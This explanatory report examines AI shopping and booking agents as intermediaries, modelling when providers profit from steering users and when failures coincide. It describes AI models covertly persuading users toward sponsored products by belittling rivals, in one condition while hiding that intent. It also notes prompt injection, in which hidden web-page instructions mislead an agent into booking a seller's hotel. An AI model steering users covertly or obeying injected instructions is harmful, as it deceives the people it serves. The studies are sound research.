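# AI agents as intermediaries between users and services: steering, suppressed options and single points of failure

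## What an AI assistant decides between a user and a service

An AI assistant is a program that people ask, in ordinary language, to find things, compare them or get something done. When someone uses one to pick a hotel or follow the news, it acts as an intermediary between them and the shops, sites and information sources ("services") they would otherwise visit directly. The company that runs the assistant and writes its instructions is the provider. Search engines have been intermediaries since the 1990s, ranking web pages for people, but assistants take over more of the work, and some now also make the booking or purchase.

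In *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2026) sort these systems into three levels, each adding to the abilities of the one before. A chatbot, such as the first public ChatGPT in 2022, answers only from what its model learned in training. An answer engine, such as Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews, also searches the web and writes up what it finds, often with citations. A task-executing agent can also act on other companies' services, for instance by booking, buying or submitting a form. Rondina and colleagues often call all three "AI agents" because they all sit between user and source. The narrower sense, an assistant that also acts, is more useful here because much depends on whether a person still takes the final action.

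Agents in that narrow sense became a mass-market product only in the second half of 2026. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, Anthropic's Duet, Google's Spark, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok Bot. Meta launched Muse in the US in September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill in forms, book travel and negotiate for a person, and it keeps working after the person closes the app. Dots came out the same month and can browse, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. On 2 December OpenAI lowered the minimum subscription for Dots from $100 to $20 a month and made them available in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists errands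 such as watching an internet bill for increases and searching several websites for flats.

Spark has similar abilities. Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes using it for shopping, travel and dinner reservations through the Chrome browser. As of August, Google did not offer Spark in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland. Duet is at an earlier stage, a research preview that Anthropic opened to some paying subscribers on 21 October.

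### One hotel booking, stage by stage

If a user types "book me a hotel in Lyon under 120 euros", roughly seven steps have to happen before there is a reservation. Real products merge or repeat some of these steps, but the decisions still have to be made.

| Stage | Who controls it | How a hotel can drop out | What the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarifying questions | The user, and the provider through the assistant's defaults | The assistant assumes "city centre" without asking | The questions, seldom the assumptions |
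| Search queries | The assistant, and the owner of the search index behind it | The assistant searches in English and the hotel's site is in French | Little, perhaps a status line |
| Choice of tools and sources | The provider, the assistant, and services that admit or block agents | The hotel sells only through a site that the assistant cannot or does not visit | Sometimes a plan or a list of sites |
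| Filtering | The booking site, then the assistant | A room at 116 euros passes the limit once the assistant adds tax | Only what survives |
| Ranking | The booking site, then the assistant | The hotel comes sixth and the assistant presents three | The top of the list |
| Summary | The assistant, under the provider's instructions | A dull or mistaken sentence puts the user off | A short text about one or a few hotels |
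| Payment | The user, the company behind the digital wallet, and the hotel | The hotel's checkout rejects the agent | The hotel, the total and a request to approve |

The user has the most say over the decisions in the first and last rows. They have less control over the first than it seems, because assistants increasingly answer their own clarifying questions from memory. Meta advertises that Muse can act on a detail the user mentioned only once, and Google lets Spark draw on location, past chats and connected apps. This spares the user some tedious questions, but an assistant might also treat a hotel gym as a requirement because the user asked for one last spring, and so exclude cheap hotels, which often have no gym.

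The provider influences every stage because it picks the model or models that do the work. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began routing a Dot's tasks among different models, some of which use much less computing power than its best one.

Most of the visible conflict so far concerns the third row. Google tells Spark users that Gemini, its assistant, will choose which sites to use before it starts a browser task, and that they should review the plan. Services can also block agents. Amazon moved to block Muse from shopping on its site almost as soon as Muse appeared, and in November United Airlines restricted agents' access to its digital platforms, including through travel agencies and comparison sites, according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. If a hotel chain in Lyon did the same, its rooms would disappear from the assistant's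 answer without any decision by the assistant's provider, and the user would have no reason to suspect a gap unless the assistant mentioned it. Some sites block agents by accident, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) includes a request that websites make sure they are not doing so.

Assistants increasingly reach services through shared technical standards. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data sources. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that developers previously had to build a separate connection for every data source. With MCP, a booking site runs a server that offers the assistant a list of tools with short descriptions, such as "search rooms" or "check availability". The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the dates and price limit, and the server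 sends back data. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares the standard to USB-C, which uses one plug for many devices. If a hotel has no such connection, the agent can still use its website through a browser, but clicking through pages designed for people is slower and more likely to fail.

Shopping protocols do a similar job for the purchase itself. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) presents Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) as a common language for assistants, businesses and payment companies. It can run over MCP. Google is extending UCP to hotels and, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the hotel version, will use it within months for bookings inside AI Mode, its conversational search. The hotel remains the legal seller (the "merchant of record"), and Google promises hotels control of what happens after the booking. A companion standard, the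 Agent Payments Protocol, provides evidence of which merchant and amount the user authorised, and until what date.

OpenAI has its own protocol, ACP, which it first built around a checkout inside ChatGPT. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), OpenAI narrowed ACP to product discovery in March 2026 and left merchants more room to run their own checkouts. This changes less for the traveller than it might seem, because discovery covers the middle rows of the table, where most of the options are eliminated.

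The user still approves each purchase. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November, the user adds a card once, then for each purchase reviews the items and total, picks the card and confirms, for example with a fingerprint. The wallet pays with a token in place of the card number. It works only for US subscribers and now covers the $20 plan (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Muse also checks with the user before it buys. OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within spending limits, product categories or time periods that they set beforehand.

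An approval screen protects well against a wrong date or price, but it is almost useless when the assistant omits a better hotel, because the user can approve the room shown without learning about the alternatives. Logs have the same weakness. Meta promises a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do, but that would help here only if it included the options Muse rejected and why.

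### How this differs from a search engine

One could object that search engines hide options too. Hardly anyone reads the fifth page of results, so a hotel listed there is effectively hidden by the search company's ranking.

Rondina and colleagues compare five layers of internet intermediation, starting with the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name such as example.com into a numerical address. With DNS, the user names the destination. With a search engine, the user picks from ranked links, and on social media, from a feed that appears without a query. In a "super app" such as China's WeChat, which combines messaging, payments and other companies' services, the user picks from the services its owner allows. With an agent, the user states a goal and the agent chooses.

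The comparison uses six dimensions: how much the user selects, whether the sources are identifiable, the form of the exchange, whether the output already existed, how the intermediary makes money, and who sets the rules. A layer counts as structurally distinct if it is new on at least one dimension, a low threshold that all five layers meet. AI agents are new on every dimension except governance, which is much as before because a private company sets the rules, but search engines were already new on four. Rondina and colleagues therefore put little weight on the count and base their argument on two changes that they think lie behind it.

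One difference is that a language model writes new text, which may match no existing source. A search engine, news aggregator or social feed retrieves and orders items that exist independently of it, and each item keeps its author or address. In the Lyon case, a search engine can rank a hotel's page low, but the page still carries the hotel's own words. An assistant's summary might mention free cancellation that the hotel never offered. This applies at all three levels, down to the simplest chatbot.

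The other change is that the intermediary makes the final selection. Users hand over the act itself only to agents, though an answer engine that names one hotel already takes over some of the choice. Rondina and colleagues argue that citations don't return the choice to the user, because the links accompany an answer the assistant has already produced, and the user can proceed without choosing among them. In the slides for *Universal Commerce Protocol* (Handa, 2026), a Google engineer approvingly describes the same change as a move from "show me" to "help me".

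This second claim goes slightly beyond what the products do now. As long as Muse and Dots ask before they buy, the user can still refuse a purchase but no longer compares the options. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) says more precisely that the set of options becomes hidden. It also uses the example of a hotel request, for somewhere like last month's hotel but closer to downtown. The user could perhaps still open the ranked list behind the recommendation, but typically wouldn't. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to fix, because delegation saves no effort if the user has to inspect every decision.

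They are also more hopeful than Rondina and colleagues, who say they set out to look for harms. Complicated wishes are hard to express in keywords, and comparing scattered results takes effort. If an assistant understood what a traveller wanted, hotels would have to compete on suiting that traveller instead of on catching the eye. This depends on the assistant acting in the traveller's interest and on somebody being able to check that it does. With a search engine, users did part of the checking themselves by looking at the alternatives.

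### Steering, suppression and single points of failure

Steering means moving a user's choice towards what benefits the assistant's provider, a sponsor or a seller rather than the user. A bad recommendation that benefits nobody else is an error, not steering. If two hotels fit a request, for example, an assistant could steer the user by ranking the one that pays its provider a commission above a cheaper, better-placed rival. Assistants can steer most obviously when they rank or summarise options, but they could also do it with a leading question at the start, such as "would you like somewhere with a loyalty programme?"

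A provider could also steer users toward its own products without being paid by another company. Colville lists 29 Google products around Gemini, among them Hotels, Flights, Maps and Google Pay, so a single company could supply the assistant, the map, the hotel listings and the payment service for one trip to Lyon. This creates an opportunity for self-preferencing, in which a company treats its own products better than those of rivals, but the list is not evidence that Google does so. Sellers may also try to steer an agent without the provider's knowledge. Google warns Spark users about prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions, perhaps invisible to people, that mislead the agent reading it. Google's examples concern stolen data and malicious commands, but a hotel could use the same technique to get itself booked.

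Suppression means keeping information or an option from the user, by refusal, omission or exclusion. It becomes censorship when someone does it to control what people may know or say. The user can see a refusal and go elsewhere. Omission happens mostly in filtering and summarising, and exclusion mostly in the choice of sources, as with Amazon's block on Muse. Governments have long used DNS to block websites, as Rondina and colleagues point out. Someone who types a blocked address usually gets an error or a notice, whereas a traveller whose assistant leaves out a hotel gets an answer that looks normal. Suppression and steering can coincide, as when an assistant drops a hotel to sell another, but a government can have an assistant omit a news story without selling anything.

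A single point of failure is one component whose fault, shutdown or takeover stops or corrupts everything that depends on it. This risk, too, is older than AI. On 19 October 2025, a defect in the automated system that manages DNS records at Amazon Web Services, which hosts a large share of the world's websites and apps, caused an outage that affected users around the world. In the hotel booking, possible single points of failure include the model, the search index, a booking site's MCP server and the wallet. A safeguard can also be one. Meta runs a second agent, the Sentinel, beside each Muse, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. Each person's Muse has its own Sentinel, so one crash would strand one user, but a faulty update to the Sentinel software could stop every Muse at once. The traveller could then still book a room by hand if the hotel's own website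 was up and the passwords were not stored only with the agent.

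## Models of when an assistant steers and when failures coincide

Suppose an assistant has found two acceptable hotels in Lyon, and the slightly worse one pays the provider $5 more per booking. If the provider recommends that one, it earns an extra $5 now but may lose the traveller as a customer. Let c be the extra commission, q the chance that the user notices the steering and leaves, and V what the provider would have earned by keeping the user. Steering pays when

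c > q × V

With c = $5 and V = $40, steering pays as long as q is below 5/40, or 12.5%. Forty dollars is the revenue, before costs, from two months of the cheapest plan that includes OpenAI's Dots. If the provider expects the user to stay for a year, V is $240 and the threshold drops to about 2%. q can't be derived from theory, but experiments have begun to measure how often people notice steering.

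Steering is less attractive to a provider when users can easily switch assistants. Suppose 15% of users would notice the steering, but half of those would stay anyway because the assistant holds their preferences, passwords and payment card. Then q is 7.5%, and the provider expects to lose $3 of future business to gain $5 from steering. If users could move their history to a rival in a few minutes, and 90% of those who noticed did so, the expected loss would be $5.40 and steering would no longer pay. Users who can easily send the same request to a second assistant are also more likely to notice the steering.

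However, users who can leave easily will also leave for other reasons, such as a rival's price cut, so each of them is worth less to the provider. If V fell to $30 in the example, the expected loss would be $4.05 and steering would be profitable again. Easy switching therefore deters steering best when users who are content with their assistant mostly stay.

A journalist or auditor might also notice steering that individual users miss. If someone shows that an assistant has been steering everybody, the provider could lose many users at once, including those who would never have noticed. For a provider with millions of users, q may depend mainly on the chance of a public scandal.

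### Paid advisers before AI

The inequality is a stripped-down version of a model that economists built for human advisers, such as mortgage brokers and doctors. In Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, an adviser believes with probability b that product A suits the customer better than product B. The sellers pay commissions f<sub>A</sub> and f<sub>B</sub>, and the adviser loses w if the customer buys the wrong product. The adviser recommends A whenever

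b ≥ 1/2 − (f<sub>A</sub> − f<sub>B</sub>) / 2w

With equal commissions, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit. If A pays $5 more and w is $40, the cutoff for recommending A falls from 50% to 43.75%. At that cutoff, A is the wrong product with probability 56.25% and B with probability 43.75%, so recommending A adds 12.5 percentage points to the risk of a bad match, the same 12.5% as before.

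The loss w could be a fine, a bad conscience or lost future business. In the last case, an adviser whose customer gets a bad match loses the licence or the market's trust, and with it all later commissions. High expected future commissions therefore make the adviser more careful today.

Inderst and Ottaviani assume that a bad match is always discovered, which is much too optimistic for an assistant. A traveller who sleeps well in the sponsored hotel has no reason to suspect that a better room was available for less money. For an assistant, q is roughly the added risk of a bad match multiplied by the chance that the user recognises it and leaves, and that chance could be very small.

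However, commissions can cancel out. If two sellers have the same costs and can both afford to bid, they bid commissions up to the same level and the advice is unbiased, however little the adviser cares about the customer. If one seller has lower costs, it pays more and gets more recommendations. This is efficient up to a point, because society spends less on making the product. Disclosure can therefore backfire in the model, because it reduces all commissions but cuts the lower-cost seller's most. It helps when the adviser has little to lose from bad advice and otherwise reduces efficiency. Disclosure also works in the model only because customers correctly infer how much a commission distorts the advice, which seems difficult for someone booking a hotel.

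An intermediary can profit from sending people to the wrong place even when they know it does this. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models an intermediary that knows which of two stores each shopper would prefer and earns money whenever a shopper visits either. The intermediary diverts search when it sends some shoppers to their less preferred store first. This increases visits per shopper but drives away those who find the extra search too much trouble. Shopping malls divert search by placing their most popular stores far apart, and supermarkets do so by keeping the milk at the back.

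The following numbers, invented for their set-up, show why the intermediary might accept that loss. A visit to the right store is worth $10 to a shopper, and a visit to the other store is worth $2. The cost of a visit, mostly time, is spread evenly across shoppers from $0 to $10. The right store pays the intermediary $1 per visit, and the other pays $3. If the intermediary always sends people to the right store first, everyone uses it, a fifth of them also visit the second store, and it earns $1.60 per shopper. If it misdirects a quarter of them, the 16% of shoppers with the highest visiting costs stop using it, but its average revenue rises to $1.92 per shopper, including those who left. Shoppers know the odds of being misdirected, so the only restraint on the intermediary is that some of them leave.

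Subscriptions should reduce an assistant's incentive to steer users. Hagiu and Jullien (2013) find in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* that platforms have weaker incentives to divert search when they charge consumers for access, probably because a worse service also earns them less in fees. In the earlier paper, however, access fees alone reduce the incentive but don't remove it. An assistant with a $20 plan therefore deserves somewhat less suspicion than a free one funded by sellers.

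An intermediary that owns one of the sellers has a reason to steer customers to it even without a commission. In *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, de Cornière and Taylor (2019) study how this bias changes sellers' behaviour. Extra recommendations bring the favoured seller more customers, so it has more reason to increase what it earns from each one. If sellers compete on price, it does this by charging more, so bias always hurts consumers. If the sellers are free websites funded by advertising, better content may attract both readers and advertisers. The favoured site then has more reason to invest in quality, and consumers sometimes gain overall, even though the intermediary sends some of them to a site that suits them less well.

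An assistant that favours its provider's own hotel-booking service looks like the first case, since booking sites compete largely on price. One that favours its provider's free map might be the second. In the model, forcing the intermediary to give both sellers equal prominence never works, and warning consumers about the bias or splitting up the company helps only when interests conflict.

A company may give bad recommendations even when it has no rival to disadvantage. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) finds conditions under which a monopolist, making personalised recommendations for its own product, will recommend purchases that reduce welfare.

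### Markets where an AI does the choosing

All these models treat the intermediary as one firm making a deliberate choice. But an assistant is also software with predictable quirks, which other companies can exploit without paying its provider.

In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulates a marketplace that ranks products, six sellers that write the descriptions and bid for prominence, and a shopping agent that chooses. The agent is a formula that scores each product on quality and price, then adds bonuses for a favourable position in the list, a badge, a manipulative description or a decoy beside it. Affonso set the bonuses to match biases that researchers had measured in language models, especially position bias, the tendency to choose an item because of its place in a list. Over 20,000 rounds, the marketplace and the sellers learn by trial and error what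 earns them the most.

| Who learns | Change in consumer surplus |
| --- | --- |
| Marketplace only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Consumer surplus here is the quality of the chosen product minus its price. Sellers acting alone help consumers because better sellers have higher margins and can spend more on their descriptions. When the marketplace lets sellers buy their position, the better sellers' advantage shrinks, and the worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%. When sellers and the marketplace both learn, consumer surplus falls by more than twice the 17.4% predicted by adding their separate effects.

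Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because the marketplace and the sellers exploit the same agent without communicating. "Collusion" is a stretch, since nobody coordinates or punishes anyone, but competition law might miss the behavior for the same reason, because it looks for agreements. In a further test that fixed how heavily the ranking counted bids, the sellers' tricks hurt consumers only when the marketplace ignored quality completely. At bid weights of up to two-thirds, the tricks still helped consumers.

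The model's main weakness is that its agent never learns. Position bias accounts for 79% of the harm, and the harm disappears if the agent has no biases. The calibration data come from 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which are now several generations old. A provider that wants to keep its users has a reason to remove such biases, so the 37% figure describes what could happen if providers don't try to remove them, or try and fail.

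An honest and unbiased AI can still leave some people worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with three products: A is the best, B is middling and C is basic. A marketplace hosts two of them, and shoppers without the AI see only those two. The AI has access to all three and ranks them accurately by each shopper's preferences. Under what the paper calls assistance, the AI shows the top two and the shopper picks one. Under delegation, the AI picks one and the shopper approves or declines it, as with Muse or Dots. When shoppers compare products themselves, they give too much weight to price or quality, whichever differs proportionally more between the products.

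For example, a night in hotel A is worth $200 to a traveller, a night in B $160 and a night in C $60. Price stands out, so the traveller gives quality only half its true weight.

- Without AI, the choice is A at $90 or C at $22. A's extra quality feels worth $70 and costs $68 more. The traveller books A and comes out $110 ahead.
- With an assistant, competition has pushed A down to $85, and the shortlist is A or B, with B at $62. A's extra quality now feels worth $20 and costs $23 more. The traveller books B and comes out $98 ahead.

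The traveller has lost $12 even though A became cheaper and the assistant ranked it first. (The prices are invented, but the choice rule is from the paper.) Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. It affects only some shoppers, and when the marketplace hosts A and C, total consumer surplus still rises in every assistance equilibrium they find.

Delegation avoids the paradox, since the agent would book A. But it also removes the shoppers' fixation on price, which had been keeping prices down, so whether consumers gain depends on how much competition there was before. In an example using the paper's formulas, the qualities are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, willingness to pay for quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the attribute that stands out less has a weight of 0.8. If the marketplace hosted A and C, delegation cuts A's price by 32%, and consumer surplus rises by 41%. If it hosted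 A and B, which were already competing closely, delegation raises A's price by 22% and B's by 6%, and consumers lose about 7.5% of their surplus, even though the market with the agent is the same in both cases.

The marketplace does at least as well with delegation while hosting A and B as under any other AI design that Guo and colleagues can compare, because it then earns commission on the two largest revenue streams. Compared with the best arrangement without AI, this design can leave the marketplace and consumers both better off or both worse off. The AI ranks honestly in all these cases, so a test that checked only for steering would not detect a problem.

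### The argument that agents weaken gatekeepers

Using a market takes work, because buyers have to find sellers, compare them, haggle and check that they deliver. The optimistic view, which Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue for in *The Coasean Singularity?*, is that agents could do most of this very cheaply. An agent can read every review and ask for dozens of quotes, while a person stops after a few options. It also gives someone who buys a house once a decade some of the experience of a professional. Many gatekeepers are powerful because searching elsewhere is tedious, so they should lose some of that power if software does the searching.

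Guo and colleagues find the same effect in their model, where the seller outside the marketplace goes from no sales to a positive profit under either kind of AI. As a real case, they cite Amazon's Shop Direct, which now includes over 100 million products from more than 400,000 outside merchants. But Amazon runs that service itself, so the merchants bypass Amazon's catalogue by using Amazon's assistant.

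A second worry is that sellers will recover their losses from people who have no assistant. Older theory predicts that if some customers avoid a hidden fee, sellers will raise the advertised price for everyone. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this idea in a simulated car-rental market in which language models played the renters, the assistants and six sellers. Half the renters received an assistant that could cancel a pre-ticked add-on with the renter's approval.

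Renters with an assistant saved $13.70 a day if sellers did not respond, and $8.70 once sellers adapted. About $3.70 of the lasting saving came from avoiding taxi fares rather than fees, because unassisted renters sometimes failed to book a car and had to take taxis. Sellers raised the daily rate by $4.40 but also cut their fees, which helped everyone. People who never had an assistant paid $0.38 more per day, with a margin of error of $0.94, so there was no detectable harm to them. A simpler simulation, which used fixed rules instead of language models, had predicted that they would pay $3.60 more.

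The simulated renters read the rental terms on 82.5% of days, whereas field tracking found that between 0.1% and 1% of real shoppers open a licence agreement. Real people may therefore gain more from an assistant that reads for them, or sellers may defend hidden fees harder when most customers never read the terms. Huang and Xiao cite some supporting evidence from people, a randomised marketplace experiment in which a shopping tool that displayed full prices removed most of the overcharge from hidden fees.

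Sellers could also obstruct the assistants, whose success rate fell from 97% to 13% when cancelling required a phone call. Shahidi and colleagues describe another problem, which can arise without bad intent. If agents make applying for a job take almost no effort, people will apply indiscriminately. Employers have already reported several times as many applications as before.

The optimists seem right that a loyal assistant would be valuable and would take business from some of today's gatekeepers, but these models assume the assistant is loyal. In the model by Guo and colleagues, the marketplace that provides the AI earns commission on the products it hosts, but this revenue never affects the ranking. Huang and Xiao include no payments from sellers to the assistant's provider. Both models therefore show what users would gain if providers didn't steer. An assistant that saves people $8.70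 a day would also be hard to give up. This makes V large, which discourages steering, but it also gives users who notice steering a reason to tolerate some of it.

### When everyone's assistant fails at once

A monoculture, in which many people rely on the same model, can do damage even if nothing breaks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human judgement or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Under fairly general conditions, there are cases where each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet together they hire worse people than if both had relied on their own judgement.

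The same thing can happen with hotel rooms. Three rooms are left in Lyon, two quiet and one noisy, and two travellers book one after the other in random order. A traveller's own ranking puts the noisy room first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The assistant's ranking puts it first only 10% of the time, second 44% and last 46%. The two travellers' own rankings are independent of each other, but the assistant gives both the same list. A traveller's chance of ending up in the noisy room is then:

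| | Other traveller judges alone | Other traveller uses the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges alone | 26% | 28% |
| Uses the assistant | 18% | 27% |

Using the assistant is better in both columns, so both travellers use it and end up at 27% when they could have had 26%. The result is worse because whoever books second gets the assistant's second choice, which is the noisy room 44% of the time. If both had judged for themselves, the second traveller would have assessed the remaining rooms afresh and taken the noisy one 32% of the time.

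The loss is small in this example, and it arises only because the travellers compete for scarce rooms. If both wanted a toaster that never sells out, the more accurate assistant would be better for everyone. Personalised rankings would also reduce the loss, since the travellers would then see different lists.

The other danger of a monoculture is that failures coincide. Suppose each of N users has a chance p of being let down on a given day, and the correlation between any two users' failures is ρ, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The share of users who fail on that day averages p, whatever ρ is. Its variance is

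p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

For a large number of users, the second term in the brackets approaches zero and the variance is about ρp(1 − p). With p = 1% and independent failures, almost exactly 1% of users fail every day, and the standard deviation is 0.01 percentage points for a million users. If the failures are fully shared, the average is still 1%, but everybody fails on one day in 100 on average and nobody fails on the other days, so the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points.

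Whether the difference matters depends on what happens to users when their assistants fail. Hotels can take phone bookings from 1% of their customers every day but not from all of them on one day. But a shared failure is obvious, so engineers will probably fix it quickly, whereas a fault that affects a scattered 1% of users might go unnoticed for months.

Competition among providers reduces ρ, but unequal market shares and shared infrastructure limit the reduction. If a provider's failure hits all its users and providers fail independently, ρ is the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same provider. This equals the sum of the squared market shares, which competition authorities use to measure concentration. Four equal providers give ρ = 0.25 and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, half that of a monopoly. If one provider has 70% of users and three have 10% each, the standard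 deviation is about 7 points. If all four depend on the same cloud service, ρ is 1 for failures of that service.

Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes even when they share no hardware. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among three wrong options. Errors were more correlated between models with the same provider or architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers and architectures.

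The 60% describes the answers two models give when both are wrong, so it is not a value of ρ, which depends on how often they are wrong on the same question. The finding about accurate models still matters for the formula, because better models lower p and may raise ρ. If the error rate halved from 10% to 5% while ρ doubled from 0.3 to 0.6, the standard deviation would hardly change, rising from 16 to 17 percentage points. Users would face fewer errors on average but would be about as exposed to days with many errors.

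The similarity between models seems to extend beyond multiple-choice tests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different companies' models also give strikingly similar replies to open-ended requests, which make up most of what assistants are asked. But models can still behave differently. When Huang and Xiao replaced only the sellers' model in their rental market with one from another family, the sellers went from charging hidden fees most of the time to charging none 87% of the time.

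Similar models also make steering harder to catch. Asking a second assistant is the easiest way to check the first, but if both leave out the same hotel, the user doesn't learn of the omission and q barely rises. Sellers benefit too, because a product description that exploits a bias in one widely used model works on all of that model's users. By contrast, Affonso points out that a trick that sways some human shoppers fails on others.

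## Experiments on people who choose with an assistant's help

Whether steering is profitable depends on how many users change their choice and how many notice, which only experiments on people can measure. In an early experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants imagined buying one of two products and discussed them with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. The assistant had instructions to push one of the products subtly and without lying. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had pushed the other product.

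Afterwards, 39% of participants said they hadn't noticed any steering. The steering shifted choices by about 45 percentage points among them and by about 30 points among those who had noticed it, so noticing was at best a partial defence. But participants didn't spend any money, and they chose between two products, so the assistant had to argue against only one alternative.

### A bookshop with secret sponsors

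Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) set a more realistic task in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced between $3 and $10. Of the books each person saw, the software secretly marked a random fifth as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore as good as the others on average, and someone who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

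About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. The first was an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot, which fetched five books at a time and showed them in a swipeable row. In the simplest chat version, the sponsored book came first but kept its catalogue description. In the second, the model was instructed to persuade the user to choose the sponsored book. The third kept that instruction but warned users that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled each of them "Sponsored". In the fourth, the model was instructed to persuade users and hide that it was doing so.

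| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
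| Chat with orders to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero. Each chat participant talked to one of five models, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The choice of model made no significant difference.

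Placement had little effect, probably because people still compared the books themselves. All five books were shown with equally neutral descriptions, and swiping past the first took no effort. The placement result covers only the order of books that people would see anyway. A provider would have much more influence if it decided which five of the 5,495 books appeared, but in the experiment a neutral search tool made that decision.

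Models instructed to persuade wrote the comparisons between sponsored books and the others. They used 67 more words on average to describe sponsored books and were 65 percentage points more likely to connect them to the reader's tastes. They used superlatives or emotional language for nearly all sponsored books and hardly any others. Outright false claims were rare. The models were also 55 points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to the other books and 42 points more likely to give them a flat, minimal description.

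These two ways of belittling rivals predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise did. Salvi and colleagues didn't assign the tactics at random, so the models may have used them more in conversations with readers who were easier to persuade. An assistant could easily belittle a hotel in Lyon by mentioning that some guests find the street noisy, which is true of most city-centre hotels. Models told to conceal their intent almost stopped giving rivals flat descriptions, but they were still 38 points more likely to add caveats about rivals.

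Few people noticed the bias. When asked, 22.3% of those in the plain persuasion version and 14.6% of those in the concealed version said they had perceived any. Those who did mostly named the right books. The published scores imply that about 10% also reported bias in the chat version that only placed sponsored books first, so concealed persuasion raised the share by only about 5 points.

These numbers allow a rough check on the earlier hotel example, in which the sponsored hotel pays $5 extra and a user is worth $40 in future business. Compared with placement alone:

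| | Extra users who choose the sponsored option | Extra commission per user | Extra users who notice | Loss per user if all of them leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open persuasion | 34.4% | $1.72 | about 12.7% | $5.08 |
| Concealed persuasion | 13.8% | $0.69 | about 5% | $2.00 |

In both cases, steering is profitable if fewer than about a third of the extra people who notice it leave. If a user is worth $240, that threshold drops to about 6%. The experiment can't show how many would leave, because participants had no other shop to use. It probably overstates how many would notice, because asking people about bias can make them suspect it when ordinary shoppers wouldn't.

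After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. In the three persuasion versions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. (The team later found that it couldn't deliver the e-books and paid out their retail price, but participants didn't know this when they chose.)

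Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuaded readers were genuinely convinced, because they were as attached to their books as anyone else. However, nearly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book, even though the books in the catalogue had an average price of $7.40. Most participants apparently cared little about the book they had picked, so their equal attachment is weak evidence of conviction. Their lack of interest may also help explain why they were so easy to persuade.

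### Advice with a right answer

A sponsored novel may suit a reader as well as any other, so the bookshop can't show whether steering left people worse off. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice in which one option was always worse. Investors paid a fixed amount x into an index fund in each of six periods. They chose between two funds that tracked the same index, each with a fee β on every payment and a fee α, a percentage of the final value. What an investor gets back is proportional to

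(x − β)(1 − α)

Fund A charged 2 units per payment and 9% at the end, and fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone paying in 50 units, A gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 and B gives 44 × 0.97 = 42.7, so A is better whatever the market does. B is better for payments of 67 units or more. Without advice, more than a third of investors got this simple calculation wrong.

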